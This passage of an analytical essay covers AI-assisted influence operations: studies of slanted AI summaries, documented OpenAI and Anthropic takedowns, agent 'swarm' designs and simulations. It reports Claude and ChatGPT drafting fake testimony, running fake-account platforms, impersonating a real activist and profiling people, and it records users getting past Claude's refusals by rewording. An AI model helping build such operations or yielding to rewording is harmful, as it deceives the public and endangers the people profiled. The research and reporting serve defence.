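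It is much harder to tell whether a true sentence misleads than whether a sentence praises social media. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), judges labelled conversations in which a person or a language model tried to persuade someone to choose a particular answer to a question. Agreement (kappa) on statements that were technically true but misleading was only 0.36, lower than for any other category.

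A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right, either, because they may all be applying the same poor rule. Entman complained that coders often just count positive and negative statements, without asking which ones readers will notice. A coder who did that would give the first library article credit for mentioning the Monday closure, although few readers would think about it afterwards.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) uses a language model to test whether other models slant true facts. Each of its 160 scenarios has three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The model under test summarises the six facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as a company that wants people to take up a financial product. Nobody tells it to mislead. A second model then codes the summaries by matching each sentence to the facts and judging the wording.

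One of their scores is the share of the favourable facts that a text includes minus the share of the unfavourable facts it includes. If the decision is the new hours, the "open late" article scores 3/3 − 1/3 = +0.67 and the "cuts hours" article scores −0.67. Scores for the 12 models and settings they tested hardly changed when the models had a goal. The models still included almost 99% of the facts on both sides.

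The models slanted their articles mostly through order and wording. When given a goal, they put a favourable fact before an unfavourable one about 11 percentage points more often. All 12 models also shifted towards wording that suited the institution, such as describing a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were consistently more neutral. Checking whether an article contains the main facts would therefore miss most of this slant. The crude omissions in my library articles are easier to catch than what a model would probably write.

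The judge is the weak point of automated coding. Here, the judge was a small model that was given the institution's goal and which side each fact supported. This information may have biased it toward finding slant. It also judged the neutral summaries, which should cancel part of the error, and human checks on a sample largely agreed with its judgments.

Giannouris and colleagues could measure omission only because they had chosen all six facts themselves. Omission is harder to measure in accounts of real events, because somebody must first decide which facts a complete account would contain.

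Researchers can avoid some of these judgements by counting how often different outlets use certain phrases about the same subject, relative to everything else the outlets publish. The counts would show, for example, if one newspaper keeps writing "late opening" and another "cuts". This method works on thousands of articles at once. But outlets may choose different words because they have different readers or cover different parts of a story. Counts are also hard to compare across languages, and LKM's sites used about 20. A word count also won't reveal a missing fact unless the researcher already knows what to look for.

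### What slanted assistants do to people's views

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds of them had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up either to favour social media or to criticise it. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own opinion, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

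For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions, asked what they had been thinking, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. AI suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they wanted to write. The writers decided whether they agreed with a suggestion and then built on it, but they still felt in full control because they could delete anything.

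Topics from the assistant's suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The assistant selected an aspect of the subject, and the writers supplied the arguments themselves. Some of the association may come from writers influencing the suggestions, which also respond to what a person has already typed.

Slanted summaries have a similar effect on people who only read them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed which policies people supported and what they intended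 to do.

These experiments don't separate the effect of slant from the effect of false statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued that it was true. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, they told the model to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points.

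Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of the model's claims as false, so the 4.6 points aren't due only to true statements. But in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 5 points, and nearly all of the theories were false. Mostly true statements can move people towards a false conclusion, though lies moved them much further.

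This may be why persuaders who are free to lie rarely limit themselves to true but misleading statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements and no false ones. An operator who has to get past fact-checkers has more reason to use only true statements.

Language models can rewrite text without slanting it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that 41,331 summaries of American news articles, made by three web browsers, were broadly accurate and less politically biased than the originals. The writing assistants and the conspiracy-promoting model were slanted because researchers had told them to be.

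### Where advocacy ends and misuse begins

A residents' group that wants to keep Monday opening could publish the "cuts hours" article under its own name. The article would leave out the survey and the children's books, but campaign leaflets generally leave out inconvenient facts. If an advertising agency published both articles, word for word, in two fake local newspapers, it would be running an influence operation.

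The case for acting against the slant is also serious. Costello and colleagues point out that fact-checkers can't flag a technically accurate claim. Most people in the writing experiments didn't notice anything wrong. In ordinary politics, readers have some protection because opponents frame the same events differently and people hear from both. A network like LKM's weakens that protection by giving each audience its own version from what looks like a local paper. AI companies also have evidence that readers lack. Someone reading a finished article can't tell whether the writer omitted a fact on purpose, but Anthropic could see the instructions.

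However, harmless users give very similar instructions. An editor who wants a story to be better received by readers on the other side also asks a model to reword it to suit them. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that conservatives received news headlines better after a language model reworded them to remove their slant, with no backlash among liberals. The researchers tested only headlines and warn that the effect may not hold for whole articles.

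A ban on slant would also cover fundraising letters, newspaper opinion columns and university brochures, since models slant their summaries when they write for an institution that wants something. Somebody would have to decide what the unslanted version is. Entman thought it futile to look for the public's "real" opinion among differently framed polls, because people would first have to agree on which frame was the most accurate and fair. An AI company would face the same problem on every political subject, and its judges would barely agree on what is misleading.

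Concealment is much easier to establish than slant. LKM's journalists did not exist, and shared hosting connected its 70 "independent" sites to a single account. Establishing this did not require deciding who was right about Congo. The objections to acting on slant in general are stronger, and companies do better to act on hidden origin and coordination.

An instruction to present unverified claims as confirmed is different, because the user is asking the model to assert something that neither of them knows to be true. A company can refuse such instructions without taking a political side. Readers would still have to deal with plenty of slanted writing that is openly signed. A short warning that models may argue selectively gives them some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

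## Fake people, front organisations and planted articles

A new account on X costs almost nothing, but it has no readers and no reputation. A newspaper or human rights charity may have spent decades building both, so operators would rather speak through one. Some operators invent journalists and experts and place their articles in real outlets. Others set up research centres, copy existing charities, or create enough fake accounts to look like a crowd.

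Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, which was getting the material in front of people in a credible way. By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations. Those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This is partly true by definition, because OpenAI's scale for rating reach puts material that appears in mainstream media in a higher category.

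### "Dark Clark": a Russian front with real researchers

OpenAI named one of its October 2026 cases "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a persona who supposedly led the Social Research Center in Latin America. The people behind the persona, who appeared to be in Russia, presented the centre as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. They used Clark's name to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, as Lautman (2026) describes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, interviewed experts and wrote reports, and the centre published more than 60 articles.

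According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI thinks the ChatGPT users probably controlled the centre because they discussed wage scales, hiring and dismissals. They could also have been employees, or outsiders reporting on it. OpenAI called the centre the most complex front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years. It isn't obvious how research on the Indian diaspora helps Russia, but the operators may have wanted a respectable name to use later.

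ChatGPT played little part in these campaigns. The operators mostly used it to write internal reports to an unidentified superior, and for most of their campaigns OpenAI did not see them create any content with it. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. OpenAI can't see what people do with other companies' models, so AI may have played a larger part than it found. The internal reports gave the operators away. Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub told Huo that they had been looking for a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

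Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to make hired writers unnecessary, but these operators still hired people. A model can write 60 articles in an afternoon, but it can't supply a real person for readers to find when they look up the author, as they would with a genuine report.

The operators' widest-reaching hoax needed little writing. By their own account, they emailed schools in Lima in May 2026 from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. They said some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested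 an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

Nearly everything in this story except the email was real, including the school and the event. A reporter who phoned the school would have confirmed it, and only someone who asked the education authority why it had ordered the event would have discovered the deception.

The operators' outright fabrications met more resistance. In Ecuador, they spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. The denial shows that the rumour had spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it.

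Much of what OpenAI knows about these campaigns comes from the operators' reports to their superior, in which they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Press coverage confirms that the Bandera story spread, but the evidence that these operators sent the email seems to come mostly from their own claims.

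OpenAI says the accounts originated in Russia but does not name an organisation. Its best lead is Politology, which grew out of the influence branch of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has reportedly taken Politology over. Johnson reports that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology, such as an invented story that President Milei of Argentina had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. These claims are weak evidence of a connection, because the operators habitually claimed other people's work and may well have claimed Politology's too.

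### "Bogus Bylines" and the scholar from Bergen

The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time depended much more on the model's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails pitching the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under the seven names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

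Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to NBC News figures that Huo cites. The site did not answer Huo's request for comment and has since removed the author pages. Another persona wrote for Daily Kos, a progressive American site. Daily Kos replied that the posts were in its community section, where anyone can sign up and publish without prior review by staff. The total of almost 100 also includes syndicated copies, so the operators persuaded editors fewer times than that.

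The operators did persuade some editors, and Linvill thinks AI made the difference because it gave them English that legitimate outlets took as authentic, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder to produce a few years earlier. That seems right for this case, because the operators pitched by email and editors had little besides the writing to judge them by. The outlets were small to medium-sized, and some may have been short of contributors.

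The same people also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments got few views, likes or replies. The articles had a far better chance of finding readers because they appeared in outlets with established readerships, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook, as Antoniuk reports. But an outlet's followers don't necessarily read a particular article, and many of the articles also drew few comments or shares.

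OpenAI said the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but it could not identify the firm or a client.

An invented expert can be more useful than an invented journalist because editors and readers defer to credentials. The African articles about the Nobel Peace Prize and other subjects came from an operation OpenAI called "No Bell". Many carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen and worked at an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI searched Norway's national research database and the university library's catalogue and found nobody by that name. A photograph that other websites presented as Godsin also appeared in a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian legal networking site.

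Godsin's name was on 53 articles, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. One of the 53 praised Russia's presence in the Central African Republic, and another accused a British charity of stirring up protests in South Africa. Any of the editors could have run OpenAI's searches in a few minutes. The operation also had Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets, the largest with about 3,000 followers. One page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators seem to have acquired it from someone else. Meta, which gave OpenAI the lead, removed the pages. OpenAI judged that the ChatGPT account "likely originated in Russia" and did not name an organisation.

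Supporters of other governments also place generated articles on news sites. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) reports that accounts of likely Chinese origin generated Spanish-language articles that news sites in Latin America published.

### Institutions as cover

The International Burke Institute borrowed names as well as articles. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, none of whom had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who had not known the site was using her name. Two of the listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed.

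To do this, the operators needed a web domain, a street address in Israel and other people's work, but not a language model. The promotional posts from ChatGPT generally had few views, but the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One of them, the German-language "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government in posts that one of the ChatGPT users had generated.

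In a statement quoted by *The Jerusalem Post*, the institute "strongly rejects" a *Le Monde* report, based on OpenAI's findings, that called it a "real-fake Israeli think tank" and linked it to foreign information operations. It also said that it had chosen its location in Israel deliberately. OpenAI considers it very likely that the ChatGPT accounts originated in Russia. But it also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and it could not determine how they were connected to the operators. OpenAI therefore has better evidence about who promoted the institute than about who runs it. Regardless of who was responsible, anyone can verify the copying by comparing the institute's articles with the originals.

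An operator who copies a real charity's identity can exploit its existing record. Anthropic removed an account whose user ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and against critics of the United Arab Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The user created a front charity with the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published state-written human rights reports under its name. They also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group and wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with neither speech to mention the Emirates. Diplomats who heard the speeches would have taken them for independent witnesses' accounts of a war, although one side's supporters had written them.

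Claude drafted the testimony, the reports and the intelligence briefs. It also helped profile 18 members of the European Parliament and compile dossiers on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates. A standing file of instructions kept Claude on the same mission over hundreds of sessions. But the plan still needed two people willing to speak at the UN, and about 300 fake influencer accounts that, according to Anthropic, the user paid for. An internal report described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset".

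Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the plan worked. In its overview of trends, it lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case, it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The more cautious account is safer to rely on. Anthropic links the operation to Emirati government officials with high confidence. The instruction file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, but that alone would not prove they had asked for it. Anthropic may have stronger evidence that it has not published.

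The operators in the Central African Republic already had an outlet, Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, according to *Manufacturing Enemies* (2026) by All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that tracks the group. The Russian-speaking user who scored the staff's articles with Claude also used it to turn anti-French and pro-Russian talking points into scripts and posts that seemed to come from local journalists. The operators also sought airtime on the national broadcaster, offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange.

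The user wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would go after them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The radio station had made a similar accusation in May 2024, when it published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American charity, under a headline that called him an American spy. All Eyes on Wagner disputes the accusation, citing 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents.

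Anthropic assesses that the user was Politology's local media coordinator and that the Russian state directed the operation, but it doesn't give a level of confidence. Some outside evidence comes from All Eyes on Wagner, which found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions and published a report in July 2026 on Politology's use of both in the country, as Lautman recounts. However, Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, so the two attributions aren't fully independent.

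### Crowds for hire

Fake accounts have less authority than a charity or a newspaper, but an operator can use them to make another source look popular or well confirmed. The campaign for Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, used them for both purposes. OpenAI named it "Trolling Stone" because its operators pestered the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had described Rudnev as an "extravagant guru".

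The operators set up Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, all registered on 14 and 15 October 2025. Where Facebook showed who managed these pages, the managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The operators used ChatGPT to write short general news items for the pages and to translate articles about the case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. Other accounts in the network then generated comments on those articles, so most of the discussion came from the operation itself.

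The attack on the magazine was more elaborate. A Russian speaker used ChatGPT to edit an article that appeared to refute the magazine's reporting. It came out the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Fake accounts then linked to it in comments under the magazine's posts about music, so fans who followed the link would have found what looked like another journalist disputing the magazine's reporting.

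The Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. As with the Iranian articles, the operators did better with established outlets. Several regional news sites in Argentina seem to have published their articles, though OpenAI could not confirm how the articles were placed. OpenAI thinks parts of the activity very likely originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and other parts likely came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The Pakistani part was connected to a firm or person hired by a client that OpenAI did not name.

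Anthropic found a much larger network of fake accounts for sale in Malaysia. A user had built a platform with Claude that ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse". The platform was presented as a tool against disinformation, but its sales documents described it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic found "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it.

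AI contributed more here than in the other cases, because Claude helped to build the operation's systems as well as write its content. The user combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Claude also wrote the software that managed the accounts, rewrote news for the site, and produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. It objected to some requests, including one for a dossier that it identified as political defamation, but the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. The user still had to obtain the voter data, keep a thousand accounts running, and find customers. They pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

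One setting let a customer choose how many artificial views a post should get. Anthropic saw a request for a million views for the prime minister's account, but does not say he knew about it. The platform's dashboard recorded views in the millions for a senior official, which Anthropic could not verify. The seller had an incentive to show customers large numbers, and it controlled both the fake accounts and the software that counted their views. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread into authentic communities.

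## AI agents that run many accounts

Operators could automate a network of fake accounts long before language models existed. In a simple bot network, a person writes a message and a script makes every account post it at set times. The script doesn't respond to replies or change the message when the news changes. The Bangladeshi fake-news program had the same limitation.

### When the model decides whether to comment

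Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political leanings, for clients in several countries. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a given account should like, share, comment on or ignore it. Claude also wrote the comments and the prompts for image generators, and judged the resulting pictures.

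The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though Anthropic doesn't say how many responded. No post went viral, which the operator seems to have preferred, since the personas promoted moderate views over a long period. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that researchers need ways to evaluate relationship building as well as viral spread.

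A separate agent can run the account of each of the hundred fake residents who support the new bridge. The agent's software keeps a file with the resident's name, job, opinions and past conversations. Before each action, it gives the model the relevant parts of this file and the posts the account can see. The model chooses what to do, and the software records the result. If a resident mentions a son at the hospital in March, her agent can still refer to him in June. If her posts about ambulances get more replies than her posts about commuting, the agent can write more about ambulances. If all hundred agents share their results, they can all make the same change.

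### What counts as a swarm

Researchers call a group of such agents a swarm, but people also use the word for almost any large amount of AI-generated propaganda. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks in Africa, proposes five criteria for a swarm. The table applies them to three kinds of operation.

| Criterion | Scripted bot network | Human team using AI | Swarm |
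|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicity | Many accounts | Many accounts | Many agents or personas |
| Coordination | A script repeats central messages | People assign the work | Agents act towards a shared goal |
| Persistence | Little beyond a profile | People keep the personas consistent | Agents keep identities, memories or roles |
| Adaptation | Someone has to rewrite the script | People look at results and change course | Agents respond to engagement, moderation and events |
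| Collective agency | None | The people have it | Agents share information, divide tasks and revise tactics |

An operation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, so the researchers also describe a four-level scale. At the lowest level, people use a model to write or translate. The second level uses personas that people still largely direct, and the third uses agents that adjust their messages and targets with less supervision. At the top level, which the researchers treat as speculative, agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals.

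These criteria are stricter than most uses of the word, but they are hard for outsiders to apply. If a hundred accounts change their message overnight, a researcher who sees only the posts can't tell whether an agent or a manager decided on the change.

### The argument that swarms threaten democracy

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning. They begin with the limits of human-run operations. In 2016, one per cent of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's posts there, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues use this to illustrate limits on cost, speed and experimentation that AI could remove. The evidence is solid, but I don't think it shows those limits. The agency's problem on Twitter was that few people saw its posts, and making posts cheaper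 doesn't automatically bring them new readers.

Evidence, including the study of DC Weekly, also supports the next step in the argument, that models can write persuasive propaganda cheaply. The rest of the argument is mostly a forecast. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect agents to coordinate thousands of personas, find receptive communities, imitate ordinary users well enough to escape older detectors, and stay in those communities for years. Researchers have demonstrated some of the components, but not the whole system working on a real platform.

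They also think swarms may run "millions of micro-A/B tests", meaning small experiments that compare two versions of a message. This runs into a shortage of readers. For a conventional test, the number of views each version needs is roughly

*n* ≈ 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average share of viewers who react and *d* is the difference to be detected. If 1% react to one version and 1.2% to the other, each version needs about 43,500 views. A million such tests would need 87 billion. An agent that drops losing versions early needs fewer, but the least successful of the Rybar tweets had 57 views. Swarms could learn quickly only after they had solved the problem of finding an audience.

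The most important harm in the argument is fabricated consensus. People take cues from what others seem to believe, and a crowd's combined judgement can be very good if its members judge independently. Suppose a hundred residents estimate the cost of the bridge, and each estimate is typically £10 million too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by only £1 million. But the construction company can make the average whatever it wants if it writes all hundred estimates itself. Plenty of evidence shows that people follow crowds, but nobody has measured how far a swarm on a real platform can exploit this.

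The remaining harms are more speculative. Swarms could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life. Users who can't tell people from machines might retreat into private groups or trust only celebrities. In the extreme case, constant doubts about courts and electoral commissions could make people accept a postponed election. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call these "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, media and governments respond. Platforms lose money if users leave, so they have a reason to act, but they may settle for a tolerable number of fake accounts.

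Most of the proposed remedies don't require anyone to decide what is true. Platforms would continuously look for statistically unlikely coordination, and the public could audit this work. Platforms that refused could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Stronger identity checks could let people prove they are human while posting anonymously. Universities, charities and international bodies would pool evidence in an "AI Influence Observatory". Platforms would also stop paying for swarm content and discount fake engagement in their rankings.

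The paper acknowledges the drawbacks of its proposals. Genuine activists also post in bursts, governments could use the rules to punish platforms selectively, and swarms could file false reports so that the shields hide their opponents. Millions of people have no identity documents. The riskiest proposal is to deploy openly labelled AI agents that post counter-messages, because a government could use them against dissidents. Cutting the revenue from fake engagement looks like the safest first remedy, because it would hurt ordinary sellers of fake accounts even if swarms never become common.

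### Ten agents and a hashtag

Since nobody has observed a full swarm, researchers have built artificial ones. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 agents on a simulated social network modelled on X. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed. All 50 agents ran on the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B.

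In the "common goal" condition, the operators knew their aim but not who their teammates were. In "teammate awareness", they also knew their teammates' names. In "collective decision-making", they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, and a separate agent sent them the five most popular ones. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

| Average result | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
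|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reshares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Density of ties among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary users' reshares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

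Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Ten operators can have 10 × 9 = 90 ties, counting each direction separately, so the increase from 0.74 to 0.89 means about 80 ties instead of 67. Knowing the names had nearly as much effect as holding meetings, and Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate without central planning. The hashtag also spread faster among ordinary users in the more organised conditions, but the operators did not reach a more diverse audience.

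The word "emergent" in the title is too strong, though. The main text states that the operators received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says that the prompt listing their teammates also added "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the increase may therefore come from agents following those instructions. According to the appendix, a random draw also determined which actions agents took, while the model wrote the content. With ten operators and three runs, the experiment could easily miss smaller differences.

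One result is evidence against the fear that swarms of AI agents will blend in with ordinary users. The operator agents' posts had a similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.62 for the simulated ordinary users, which ran on the same model. Without instructions to vary their posts, the operator agents repeated each other, and better coordination made them slightly more repetitive. A human operator could tell them to vary their posts, but this would work against the consistent messaging that the agents chose on their own.

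### A campaign with 10,000 simulated readers

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a much larger campaign. Several of them, including Schroeder, also worked on the swarm papers. Their main experiments had 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 operators, run by the model Gemma 4 31B. A manager agent watched the results and sent the operators private guidance as the campaign moved through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could handle that scale.

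When a civilian encountered a post, a language model judged how relevant and persuasive it was. A fixed formula then changed the civilian's belief on a scale from 0 to 10:

Δ = *p* · *τ* · *u* · *r* · *λ* · *d* · *γ*

Here *p* is the post's persuasiveness, *τ* the civilian's trust in its source, *u* a weight for that civilian, *r* a discount for repetition, *λ* the rate at which this belief can change, *d* the direction of the post and *γ* the judge's confidence. For example, if *u* and *r* were both 1, a post against public institutions with *p* = 0.6, *τ* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.8 and *d* = −1 would lower the civilian's trust in those institutions by 0.024 points.

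The researchers ran each scenario 13 times with operators and 13 times without, and compared how far the average belief moved. The campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three differences were statistically significant.

This is a controlled comparison inside the simulator, and nobody has checked the results against real people. Olejnik and colleagues say the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". The formula changes a civilian's beliefs whenever they see a relevant post that passes the judge, so a campaign that reaches civilians will almost inevitably appear to work. The comparison runs also had no operators, so the experiment doesn't test whether adaptive agents are more dangerous than older bots, and a thousand scripted accounts repeating a slogan might have done just as well.

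Simulations like these are still useful for studying coordination. Researchers know exactly which accounts belong to the operators, which they rarely know on a real platform, and they can change the feed's rules and rerun the campaign. But artificial readers don't get bored, mute accounts or talk to their families about what they read unless someone programs them to. Researchers could usefully test a simulator by running the Internet Research Agency's real posts through it and checking whether exposure is as concentrated as it was in 2016. If it weren't, the simulator would be a poor guide to how far a swarm could reach.

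AI companies also have difficulty determining whether their own models can run influence operations. In July 2026, Anthropic found that a version of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards was still well below the capability needed to run one autonomously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, reported that a similar version of Mythos 5.1 scored in a range associated with the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated. The models may well be capable enough by now, but these tests can't show whether they are.

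### A cloned activist

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, is an exiled opposition movement with a political front called the National Council of Resistance of Iran. Anthropic linked the MEK to a group of people who shared an AI agent named "Viktor", which ran on Claude. The agent's memory files held banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One user added the movement's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. With these files, the agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The Emirati campaign also relied on stored instructions.

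The operators also told the agent, in Persian, that it was now a particular real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise the account was AI-assisted. The operators also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

The operators also used the conversations to gather intelligence, analysing 51,944 archived messages and compiling psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They built other profiles from more than 500 social media channels, grouping people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. A leak of these files could put people in danger, whatever the movement meant to do with them.

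The operation was automated, but it still involved a lot of human management. A committee approved material, and correctors passed it up to managers. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media. Anthropic thinks someone probably assigned the work centrally but could not verify this. It also could not confirm how many real people engaged with the network's supporting accounts.

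### The autonomy documented by late 2026

The 2025 network and the MEK-aligned operation both fall between the second and third levels of the ladder. Anthropic described the 2025 network as semi-autonomous. Claude chose actions for individual accounts, but Anthropic doesn't report that the personas learned from their results or divided up the work. The MEK-aligned agent had a lasting memory and responded to real people, but it worked under a committee. Neither case shows agents revising a campaign's strategy by themselves.

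Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues likewise find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect teams that mix people and AI agents to come first, because people still supply local knowledge, working accounts and credibility. Models also write less convincingly in many African languages, although moderation tools also work less well in those languages.

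AI companies couldn't see a swarm that ran on open-weight models, and a good swarm would look like a crowd of unconnected people. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence that swarms aren't in use than it would be for something easier to see. But operators also have reasons to keep people involved. The committee in the MEK-aligned case presumably wanted control over what went out in the movement's interest, and a paying client would want the same.

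Hackers have already gone further in automating their work with agents. Anthropic found hacking operations in which groups of agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input. An agent can find out immediately whether a stolen password works, but an agent that posts to influence opinion gets only a few likes, possibly from other fake accounts, and has to guess whether anyone has changed their mind.

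## Getting propaganda into chatbot answers

Operators can also try to get their claims into the answers chatbots give other people. They don't need followers to do this, and someone who would ignore a claim on an unknown website may believe it when ChatGPT or Gemini repeats it.

### Training data and live search

Suppose the company that wants a new bridge publishes twenty web pages saying that the old one failed its safety inspection. An AI company might collect these pages along with billions of others and train its next model on them. A chatbot that searches the web might also find the pages when a resident asks about the bridge, and base its answer on them.

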